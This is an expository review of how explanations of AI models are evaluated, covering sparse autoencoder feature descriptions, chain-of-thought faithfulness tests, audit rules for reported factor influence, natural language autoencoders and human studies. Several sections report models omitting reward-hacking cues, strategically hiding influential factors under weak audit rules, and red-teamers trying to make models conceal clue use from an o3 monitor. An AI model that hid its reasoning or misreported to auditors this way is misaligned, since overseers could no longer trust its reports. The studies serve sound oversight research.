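Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could test its own hypotheses, and asked interpretability researchers to write descriptions with Neuronpedia's tools. They scored all three sets of descriptions on 27 features. The embedding score in the table compares the description with the texts, using numerical representations of their meaning.

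| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

At least three things could explain why the experts did so badly. The scorer may be poor at applying careful descriptions, the features may be too messy for anyone to describe well, or the experts' descriptions may be worse than they look.

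Parkhamchuk and Payne favour the second explanation, though they call their evidence weak. They think that many features have no clean description, which would limit how high the scores can go. The best method averaged 91.6% on features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activity, and 76.7% on features where no token accounted for as much as a tenth. Each group contained just five features, but such a limit is plausible. It doesn't explain why the experts scored 16 points lower than Delphi, though, because all three methods described the same features.

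Individual cases suggest that the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, made mistakes. Delphi described one feature as the phrase "so far", and its description scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's description added "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. If the scorer had applied the expert's description correctly, it would still have accepted every text containing "so far". It would have lost accuracy only on texts that contained one of the other phrases without activating the feature, which should be rare, so it probably mishandled the longer description.

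Another expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This description scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's scored 85.5%. The expert's may be a better account of what the feature does, but detection tests how well a description identifies the texts that activate the feature, which the expert's barely addresses. The low score is fair on that measure, but it doesn't show whether the expert is right about what the feature does.

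The third explanation remains possible because the main evidence for the experts' descriptions is that they were written to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's own criteria. One description had seemed accurate in manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. An independent check on texts written from each description, like the one Huang and colleagues ran on GPT-4's descriptions, could settle such cases.

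Optimising for a flawed score can also make descriptions worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had a tool for testing how a feature affects the output, but rarely used it, because the results did not improve its detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, it tried 45 rephrasings to try to gain two points, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one outperformed both the agent and Delphi.

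The agent was also expensive, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Describing all 16,384 features of one SAE would cost about $6,400 to $27,900, and doing so for SAEs of the same size on all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would cost about $166,000 to $724,000. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, the standard procedure could describe one layer's features and score them by detection for about $100. A developer could run it on five draws for about $500, which seems a better use of the money than an agent that scores slightly lower.

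### Good scores for poor features

A description can be accurate about the texts that activate a feature even if the feature stays inactive on many similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They left out the feature's description because, when a feature stays inactive on a text written from its description, the description may be at fault rather than the feature. Their method rules out that explanation, so an inactive feature is a failure of sensitivity, provided the new texts really are similar.

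People rated new texts that had failed to activate the feature, without knowing where the texts came from. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature.

Tian and colleagues measured 2,061 features from a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Most were fairly sensitive. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Sensitivity had only a 0.24 correlation with the interpretability score. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of their original sample because those features were too rare or did not respond to shortened texts. The remaining features may be simpler than average, so the true share of insensitive features may be higher. Wider SAEs, which split the model's activity into more features,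 had lower average sensitivity.

One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one is active. A feature for mathematics might be inactive on a text about algebra because a feature for algebra is active. In the loan example, if a feature labelled "overdue payments" is inactive on an applicant's file, an auditor can't conclude that the file mentions no overdue payments, even if the label has an excellent score.

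Scores can also be high for features that reflect nothing the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights test to SAEs. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the activity of these models, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score 100 features from each SAE. In the larger models, the fuzzing scores were similar to those for SAEs trained on the real models. The gap was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer models.

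A random network can still produce features that are easy to describe. Each word enters the network as the same pattern of numbers every time, and the random layers turn it into another pattern that an SAE can pick out as a feature for that word. A description that names the word is then true and scores well. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random pattern every time it appeared, scores fell to about chance.

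The high scores are correct in that the descriptions fit the features, but they don't show that the model learned the concept in training. Heap and colleagues found that they could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. In trained models, but not in random ones, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there stand for more abstract concepts. They recommend that researchers routinely report results for a randomised model alongside those for the real one.

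*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related test that randomises part of the SAE and leaves the language model unchanged. An SAE has an encoder, which works out how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the layer's activity from the features. With either half fixed at random values and only the other trained, the language model's predictions from the rebuilt activity were only modestly worse than with a fully trained SAE. When the experimenters tried to recognise known concepts from an SAE's five most useful features, the partly random SAEs did only 3% to 8% worse. These measures assess the SAE and not the descriptions of its features, but they matter to anyone who reads a description as a statement about the model, because an SAE can do well on them with largely random features.

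### Scores and steering

One practical reason to describe features is steering, which means turning a feature up or down to change what the model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better-scoring descriptions are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored interpretability with a form of detection.

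For the steering score, researchers turned features up while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated whether the answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. A low rating on any of these lowered the overall score.

The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298. If a developer picks the SAE with the higher interpretability score from two of these SAEs, it will also be the better one for steering about 65% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for a random pick. The relationship was strongest among the SAEs with the fewest active features, and there was no clear relationship among those with the most.

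Wang and colleagues then turned up each feature, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its next token, and kept the features that caused large changes. This improved steering scores by about 52% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero. A developer who wants to turn down the features that push the lender's model towards refusal should therefore choose them by testing how they change its decisions, regardless of how well their descriptions score.

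## Explanations that language models write about decisions

A lender that uses a language model for its decisions can also ask the model to explain them in words. Three kinds of text could appear in the applicant's letter: the model's chain of thought, a self-explanation written after the decision, or a narration, in which a language model puts another model's feature attribution into words. Each has to meet a different condition to be faithful.

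The chain of thought, which the model writes before the decision, is faithful if the model reached the decision by that reasoning and the text leaves out nothing decisive. Testers can check whether the reasoning affects the decision by editing it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the lender's model still refuses the applicant after a tester changes "her debts are too high" to "her debts are low", the decision probably didn't depend on that sentence.

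Editing a self-explanation can't change the decision, because the model has already made it. A self-explanation is faithful if it states the criteria the model used, and testers check this by changing the application that the model assessed rather than the explanation.

Suppose a language model narrates the SHAP shares from the points formula in a letter to the applicant. The shares were −10 for income, −8 for debt and −6 for time in the job. The letter may misstate those numbers, or it may state them correctly when the numbers themselves misdescribe the lender's model. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) cites a recent audit of credit-scoring narrations in which language models reversed the signs of some attributions, even with carefully designed prompts. With such an error, an applicant might read that her debts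 had counted in her favour.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs and self-explanations for an identical input, so a tester who alters an application once and sees a new decision can't be sure that the alteration caused it. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate, in which case the explained decisions differ from those it would have made otherwise.

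### The hint test

To find out whether a text leaves out the real reason for an answer, a tester needs to know that reason. The hint test solves this by planting one:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, check whether its text mentions the cue.

For example, the tester could take an application that the lender's model approves and add a note that a senior manager dislikes the applicant. If the model then rejects the application and its chain of thought mentions only the applicant's debts, the chain of thought is unfaithful.

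Anthropic ran a test of this kind on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the research organisation METR describes and repeats the test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The test used hard multiple-choice questions with cues that gave away the correct answer. When the cue mimicked sycophancy, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, the model mentioned it 60% of the time. The model never mentioned the cue that mimicked reward hacking, a piece of grading code that accepted only A.

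METR got the same results for that model, within error, but found two problems with the method. The first is that the test counts a model as unfaithful for not mentioning a cue, even if it guessed the right answer without using the cue. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the questions twice without any cue, it corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt. Anthropic's follow-up work corrects for guessing but assumes that every option is equally likely, which doesn't cover a model that has already ruled some of them out. The second problem is that the rates changed with small details of how METR presented the cues. The gap between 60% and zero may therefore have more to do with formatting than with sycophancy and reward hacking.

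Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, seem to do better. *Lie to Me* reports that an earlier study found three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than comparable models without such reasoning, although that study tested only sycophantic cues.

The hint test becomes less useful as models improve. It works only when a cue changes the model's answer, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens less and less often with newer models. A low rate of unmentioned cues could then mean either that a model's explanations are faithful or that it ignores cues. The paper also quotes Anthropic's admission, in the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable test dedicated to faithful reasoning.

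*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for unfaithfulness without using cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. If the lender's model said yes both to "Is Ana a greater risk than Ben?" and to "Is Ben a greater risk than Ana?", at least one of its justifications would be suspect. The study found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely. Mayne and colleagues expect this sort of test to become less useful too, because it depends on models making reasoning errors.

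### Leaving out the clue but showing the work

METR views a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a narrative, and argues that it can be informative even when it omits a clue the model used. A model can use a simple clue without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the clue to appear in the text. But if the clue takes several steps to decipher, the model needs the scratchpad, and those steps should appear there.

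To test this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical. It kept only the problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how confidently each model could solve a clue without any chain of thought. All the clues it had copied from Anthropic's test were trivial by this measure.

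The results depended on the definition of faithfulness. The strict definition requires the model's text to acknowledge that the model used the clue, and the texts did not do so reliably even when the clues were complex. The relaxed definition also accepts a text that shows every major step. In METR's example, the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. If a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, its text gives a false source for the calculation but shows the steps. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without a chain of thought, and found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed definition.

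METR also had OpenAI's o3 read each chain of thought, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. It recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. Specialists spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would make the models hide their use of clues, but the prompts they tried made the chains of thought so odd that o3 still noticed.

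A false-alarm rate of 3.8% is high for a bulk audit. If the lender's model relied on something improper in 1% of 100,000 decisions, a detector this accurate would catch about 990 of those 1,000 decisions and raise about 3,760 false alarms. The detector might also do worse on real decisions, because METR told the models forcefully to use the clues, and the runs without clues came from easier problems, which may have helped o3 tell the two groups apart.

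The lender's case is also one where METR expects the method to fail. It names "taking protected classes into account when reviewing a resume" as a behaviour simple enough to leave no trace in the text. Marking an applicant down for her postcode is about as simple, so it may not appear in the lender's chains of thought at all, although an auditor can expect to find a more elaborate scheme there.

### Predicting the decision on a similar application

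Mayne and colleagues test whether a model's explanation of its own decision helps an observer predict what the model will decide in a similar case. It should help if it states the criteria behind the decision. This property is called counterfactual simulatability, and testing it amounts to forward simulation on an altered input. The test doesn't depend on catching the model giving a false explanation, and because the observers here are language models, it can run on thousands of explanations.

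The observer sees the original case, the model's answer and a similar case, and predicts the model's answer to the similar case twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 70% of the lender's decisions correctly without explanations and 78% with them, the gain is 8 of the 30 possible percentage points, or about 27%. The baseline matters because observers can often guess the second decision from the first alone.

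The similar cases were real records from the same dataset that differed from the original in one or two inputs. Altering records can produce combinations that make no sense, such as a patient whose medical details contradict each other. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers.

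Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 36.5%, so the best corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. The average gain was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on the moral dilemmas. Random variation in the models' answers explains part, but not most, of the shortfall. An observer who knew the open model Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have a gain of 78%, while its explanations produced a gain of 36%.

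Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models were drawing on knowledge of themselves by replacing each self-explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The gain fell slightly in every family. The largest drop was for the GPT-5 models, from 35.9% to 31.7%, while the gain for Gemma 3 fell from 35.0% to 33.2%. Observers therefore got roughly 90% of the benefit from another family's explanations. The remainder is evidence of some self-knowledge, but most of the benefit came from reasoning that any competent model might have offered for the same answer.

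A gain in prediction is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than Mayne and colleagues' definition implies. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict, so the false rule that the lender refuses everyone who earns less than £45,000 would count as faithful if it improved observers' predictions.

Despite the average, in 5% to 15% of cases all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the car was heading for four women instead, GPT-5.2 swerved into four men. Frontier models had such failures in about 7% of cases. At that rate, about 7,000 of the lender's 100,000 refusal letters would lead a careful reader to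 predict the wrong decision on a similar application.

These failures did not generally look like attempts to hide bias. In the income dataset, changes to a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes to sex, race or age made no difference. But the models had no obvious motive to mislead in these tests, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model with such a motive.

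### Choosing which reported factors to check

An auditor can ask a model for numbers, which are easier to check than prose. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model report a number between 0 and 1 for each input factor. The number should equal the factor's influence, meaning the probability that the answer changes when a tester replaces that factor. Each test requires another run of the model, so auditors can check only some of the factors, and which ones they choose affects whether the model gains by reporting honestly.

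An obvious rule is to check mostly the factors that the model reports as important. Suppose replacing the applicant's debt changes the lender's decision 80% of the time and replacing her postcode changes it 40% of the time, so the honest report is 0.8 for debt and 0.4 for postcode. For each decision, the auditor picks one factor and replaces it three times. The penalty is the squared difference between the reported number and the share of replacements that changed the decision.

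Even an honest report incurs a penalty, because three tests can only give 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If a factor has influence Δ and the model reports p, the expected penalty when the auditor runs n tests on it is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

For honest reports, the first term is zero and the second is 0.053 for debt and 0.08 for postcode. The table shows the expected penalty per decision under three rules for choosing which factor to check. Under the first rule, the chance of checking a factor is proportional to the number the model reports for it, so if the model reports zero for both factors, neither is checked. Under the second, both factors are equally likely to be checked, whatever the model reports. The third uses the second rule for 20% of checks and the first rule for the rest.

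| Report (debt, postcode) | Checks follow the report | Checks ignore the report | 20% of checks ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.8, 0.4) | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| Hide the postcode (0.8, 0) | 0.053 | 0.147 | 0.072 |
| Hide both (0, 0) | 0 | 0.467 | 0.093 |

If the report determines which factors get checked, the model does better by hiding the postcode and best by hiding everything, because a factor that it reports as 0 is never checked. The model can't avoid checks that are chosen independently of its report, and it then does best by reporting honestly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of factors, provided each has some chance of being checked. Rewarding the model for every reported factor that gets checked doesn't solve the problem, because the model then gains by claiming that factors with no influence had some.

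They recommend a mixed rule that reserves a small share of the checks, such as 10%, for factors chosen without regard to the report. In a simulation on 4,000 records, a program that picked the best report for itself was honest about roughly 98% of factors under this rule. But 10% would not be enough in the loan example, where the expected penalty would be 0.047 for hiding both factors and 0.063 for honesty. The share has to exceed about 13.5% before honesty has the lower penalty. Even at 20%, the best report is slightly false, because putting the postcode at about 0.38 instead of 0.4 shifts some checks to debt, where the expected penalty is lower.

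When the checks simply followed the report, the program reported 63% of factors honestly and the rest as 0. That figure probably overstates how well the rule worked. With the bonus added, the program exaggerated the same 63%, which had no influence. So the honest reports under the first rule were probably correct zeros, and the program had probably reported nearly all the influential factors as 0 too.

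Real language models respond less predictably. Zhang and colleagues offered five commercial models a choice of reports. When the choices included each report's expected reward, the models almost always hid the factors under the first rule and reported honestly under the second. When the models had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule, they chose strategically much less often. A model not trained on audit scores might therefore not exploit a bad rule, but a lender that decides which factors its letters mention could exploit it immediately.

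The method also shares a weakness with tests that replace one factor at a time. Under the income-or-savings rule, the "honest" report for an applicant who has both would give each an influence of 0, because replacing either one alone leaves the decision unchanged. The replacements can also mislead. In one example, a model is given a text in which John did well on a maths test and Helen did badly, and it answers that John is good at maths. Its report gives identity no influence, but its answer changes when the tester swaps the two people's identities. Zhang and colleagues treat this as hidden reliance on gender. But if the swap also exchanged the names, the correct answer would have changed too.

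### Checking the wording of every narration

Narrations are easier to audit than self-explanations, since the numbers they are supposed to describe already exist. Pan and colleagues built a check with four layers for a system that estimates how much an advanced maths course would raise a student's chance of going to university:

1. **Numbers:** the stated contributions must add up to the stated estimate, each factor named must appear with its value and its signed contribution, and every number in the prose must come from the calculation.
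2. **Factors:** the factors named must be the ones that really influence the estimate.
3. **Decision:** the recommendation must match the one that the true effect, or the original model, implies.
4. **Harm:** the text must not recommend the course to students it would harm.

In one narration, the average effect is 0.2289, five contributions bring it to 0.1949, and an unexplained remainder of 0.0201 brings it to the final 0.2150. The language model has to state the remainder, so it can't spread that amount over the named factors to make the explanation look complete.

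Software can apply the first layer to every narration without anyone reading it. Pan and colleagues required narrations written by a larger language model to pass this check before using them to train a small model that runs on a laptop. Producing roughly 7,300 accepted examples cost less than $4. They then checked all of the small model's unrepaired narrations about 1,834 other students, and 98.8% passed the check on their wording. Most failures were small errors, such as a word that gave the wrong direction for a minor contribution.

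That figure is weak evidence that the advice was right. The small model writes both the calculation and the prose, so the first layer tests whether the two agree. For the same students, the small model's estimates correlated at only 0.71 with those of the statistical model it had learned from. The statistical model advised against the course for 34 students, and the small model recommended it to all 34.

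Pan and colleagues could measure this failure more exactly in simulated data because they knew the course's true effect on each student. In the worst condition, 99.8% of narrations passed the check on their numbers, yet the small model recommended the course to every student it would harm. Most of these errors came from the statistical model, which had already recommended the course to 93% of those students. The last three layers are meant to catch such errors, but they need the true effects or, if those are unknown, the original model's output for comparison. A lender that narrates its own model's attributions has that output and could run the first three layers on every letter, but an applicant who receives one letter could at most check the sum.

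### Translating internal activity into prose

Developers with access to a model's internal activity don't have to rely on what the model writes about itself. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method for turning that activity directly into text. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) encodes the activity in one layer and then rebuilds it, but its code is an English description. One language model, the verbaliser, generates the description from the activity, and another, the reconstructor, predicts the original activity from the description alone.

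The verbaliser and the model that rebuilds the activity both start as copies of the model under study. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training these copies directly was unstable, so Anthropic first trained them on examples that paired the activity at some point in a text with Claude's summary of the text up to that point, and then trained the two together. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which follows Anthropic's method on the open model Qwen3-8B, rewards the verbaliser according to how closely the rebuilt activity matches the original.

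This scores every description automatically, without human labels. Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions are useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports in its abstract that independent methods corroborated what NLAs had revealed in Anthropic's audits of models. AI agents with an NLA also did better than agents without one on a benchmark where they investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

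The reconstruction score shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activity. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from Chalnev, who independently proposed the same kind of system. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activity among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers applied directly to the activity were better at sorting it into categories. Chalnev concluded that the result mostly confirmed that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

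A false description can score well because the two models train together. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the applicant lives by the sea" whenever the activity represents overdue payments. The reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for and rebuild the activity accurately, while a human reader learns something untrue. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls such wording a private code. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew which descriptions were true, standard training consistently produced private codes, and two obvious changes to the training did not prevent them. One change rewarded the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depends on, but it raised the score only by changing which sentences counted.

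These codes appeared in an artificial setting, so they may be rarer in NLAs for real models. But a real NLA can also score well if its descriptions get the gist right and the details wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also uses a more demanding check, which is to reverse one claim in a description at a time and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If "her debts are overdue" and "her debts are paid" lead to equally good reconstructions, the score is not evidence for either claim.

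Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an NLA still works on lightly retrained versions of its original model. Reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models they tested. A lender that adapts an open model to loan applications might therefore be able to use an NLA that someone else trained for the original model.

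Reconstruction can't establish whether such an NLA's descriptions are true, so the lender would need cases where it already knows the answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether an NLA's descriptions of English essays by native speakers of nine languages reveal each writer's native language. The lender could similarly test whether the descriptions identify which applicants have overdue payments.

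## Understanding: what people can do after reading an explanation

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping readers understand it. Researchers test understanding by giving people tasks that require knowledge of the model and checking whether those who saw the explanation do better than those who didn't.

Suppose a loan officer has read an explanation of the lender's points formula, which has a cut-off of 40. In forward simulation, she predicts the decision on a new application. Someone with an income of £38,000, debts of £4,000 and two years in the job scores 36, so she should predict a refusal. She can also say what would change the decision, such as paying off £2,000 of the debt. In an error-detection task, she looks for cases that the formula gets wrong. If a clerk types an income of £30,000 as £300,000, the formula will approve almost anyone. To catch this, she needs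 not only to know the formula but also to notice that the applicant's job doesn't pay £300,000.

Many studies measure satisfaction, trust or reliance instead of understanding. Satisfaction is how clear and helpful people say an explanation is, and trust is how much they believe they can depend on the system. Reliance is how often they follow the system, which isn't always appropriate because the system may be wrong.

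Satisfaction, understanding, trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. If the lender replaced the formula in the staff manual with a friendly paragraph about weighing each applicant's circumstances, officers might be more satisfied but predict the model's decisions less accurately. An officer who learns that the formula ignores savings understands it better and may trust it less. A light that comes on for the kinds of application the model often gets wrong could improve her reliance on the model without teaching her how it works. People can even understand a model better and rely on it less appropriately, as the apartment-price experiments below show.

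### How often researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The team read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method with people.

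The true share is probably higher, because the search phrases did not include "user study" and would have missed papers that used only that term. Many of the 18,254 papers may also make no claim about human readers. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten studies, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a closer reading of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five tested explanations with users.

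Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Some tests asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and one with grammatical errors, which measures satisfaction at most.

### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

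In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Four groups had help from a model that, like the lender's formula, multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds up the results. These groups all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. They differed only in whether the model used two factors (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether participants could see the weights. A fifth group had no model.

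After ten practice apartments, each participant went through 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual because they had only one bedroom but two and three bathrooms, respectively. The model overpriced both because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

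People who saw the two-factor model's weights were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it best by the test of forward simulation. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed an eight-factor model whose weights were hidden, although participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied their model's predictions. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't. On the two-bathroom apartment, the group with no model gave better estimates than the groups with one.

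The second experiment, with 750 people, divided all the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused participants. The results were much the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model and revised their estimates afterwards. This made it possible to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

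This measure is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. It did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one, and labeling the hidden model "Human Expert" made no significant difference either. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse than those who didn't at correcting the prices of the unusual apartments.

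Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes for the earlier failures. People who saw the weights had more numbers to attend to, so they may have overlooked the odd layout. They had also just guessed the model's inflated price, and may have stayed close to that guess when making their own estimates. People who couldn't see the weights wrongly assumed that the model would account for the extra bathrooms, so they guessed a lower, more sensible price, which may have improved their own estimates.

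The fourth experiment separated the two causes. None of its 800 participants guessed the model's predictions, so they had no earlier guess to stay close to. Half of them saw a red message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's weights did worse on these apartments than people who didn't, as in earlier experiments, but with it there was no significant difference. This fits the idea that the extra numbers distracted people, as does the finding from the first two experiments that people did worst with the visible eight-factor model.

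Visible weights did help the researchers find errors. They read the weights, saw that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the odd apartments around that flaw. An auditor looking for a model's faults is in a similar position. A loan officer working through a queue of applications is more like the participants, although she has experience they lacked. The experiments covered only one type of model and one task, and participants saw the model itself, so the experiments didn't directly test explanations such as SHAP shares.

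### Data scientists who misread the charts

Training in machine learning does not solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and a tool for explaining it. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input factor so that people can look at each one. The other five used SHAP charts of a model made of decision trees.

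The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Participants answered questions on six issues in all and identified only 2.5 on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, but only four questioned the jump at 38, and one noticed that three job categories all meant "federal employee".

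Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the jump and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the factor names so that the least important factor appeared to be the most important. These participants read the charts as accurately as the others and were as confident that they understood them. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model no less ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants gave the model a high rating for readiness.

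Participants answered reading questions such as which factor was third most important according to the explanation. A person can answer that correctly from a chart that misrepresents the model, so such questions test whether people can read an explanation, not whether they understand the model. Participants using the additive model did better on these questions and needed less mental effort than those using SHAP. But the two tools explained different models, so the charts may not account for the whole difference.

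Kaur (2024) reports that several studies have found both lay users and practitioners misusing explanation tools and trusting them too much. This also matters for audits, because an auditor who accepts a suspicious chart without questioning it will miss the fault it reveals.

### A single change or a range

In its letter, the lender could give the refused applicant a point counterfactual, telling her that she would get the loan if she reduced her debts to £2,500. It could instead give her an interval counterfactual, telling her that she would get the loan with any level of debt from zero to £2,500. The interval tells her more about how the formula behaves.

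Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared types of explanation with 236 people who estimated house prices in the Netherlands. The AI predicted prices from ten input factors. Each participant saw its predictions either with no explanation or with one of three types: SHAP scores, point counterfactuals, or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000.

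The experiment had three parts. For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and the explanation and estimated the true price. For another 20, they saw only the facts about each house and estimated both its price and the AI's prediction. For the last 30, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. A better total score improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

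In the first part, only the interval group estimated prices significantly more accurately than people with no explanation. Röber and colleagues treat this as a gain in understanding of the model. But the AI's prediction was on the screen, so people could also have done better by staying closer to it. The second part properly tests forward simulation. After 20 examples, the four groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the AI, even though one group had seen only predictions and no explanations.

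The claim in the paper's abstract that the results "clearly show the superiority" of intervals over the other explanations is too strong, because direct comparisons between types of explanation showed no significant differences. Compared with no explanation, the intervals only just reached significance and the point counterfactuals narrowly missed it (p = 0.079).

In the third part, the interval group left the estimate to the AI more often than the group with no explanation, except when the researchers hid three of the ten factors. People tended to make larger errors when they made the estimate themselves, so relying more on the AI was probably useful here. The researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they can't tell whether people would have stopped relying on it if it had been inaccurate.

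### Carrying an explanation over to a related task

People who learn how one model works may assume that a similar model works the same way. A loan officer who knows the formula for personal loans might misjudge the one for mortgages. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) tested explanations that present the second model as a set of changes to the first.

In the health example, participants first learned the weights that explain a prediction of diabetes risk. The explanation for heart disease then showed how to change each weight. Body mass index kept roughly the same influence, age counted for 1.6 times as much, and average blood sugar counted for about a fifth as much and in the opposite direction. The method favours explanations in which most weights stay the same, so people have less to remember. A second example used models that predict fine and coarse particle pollution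 in the air.

For the second task in the first experiment, each of the 400 participants received no explanation, the first task's explanation again, a separate explanation, or the one that marked the changes. They then predicted outputs for new cases and tried to recall the weights. Wang and colleagues report that people who saw the changes marked were best at predicting the second task's outputs and at describing how the two sets of weights were related.

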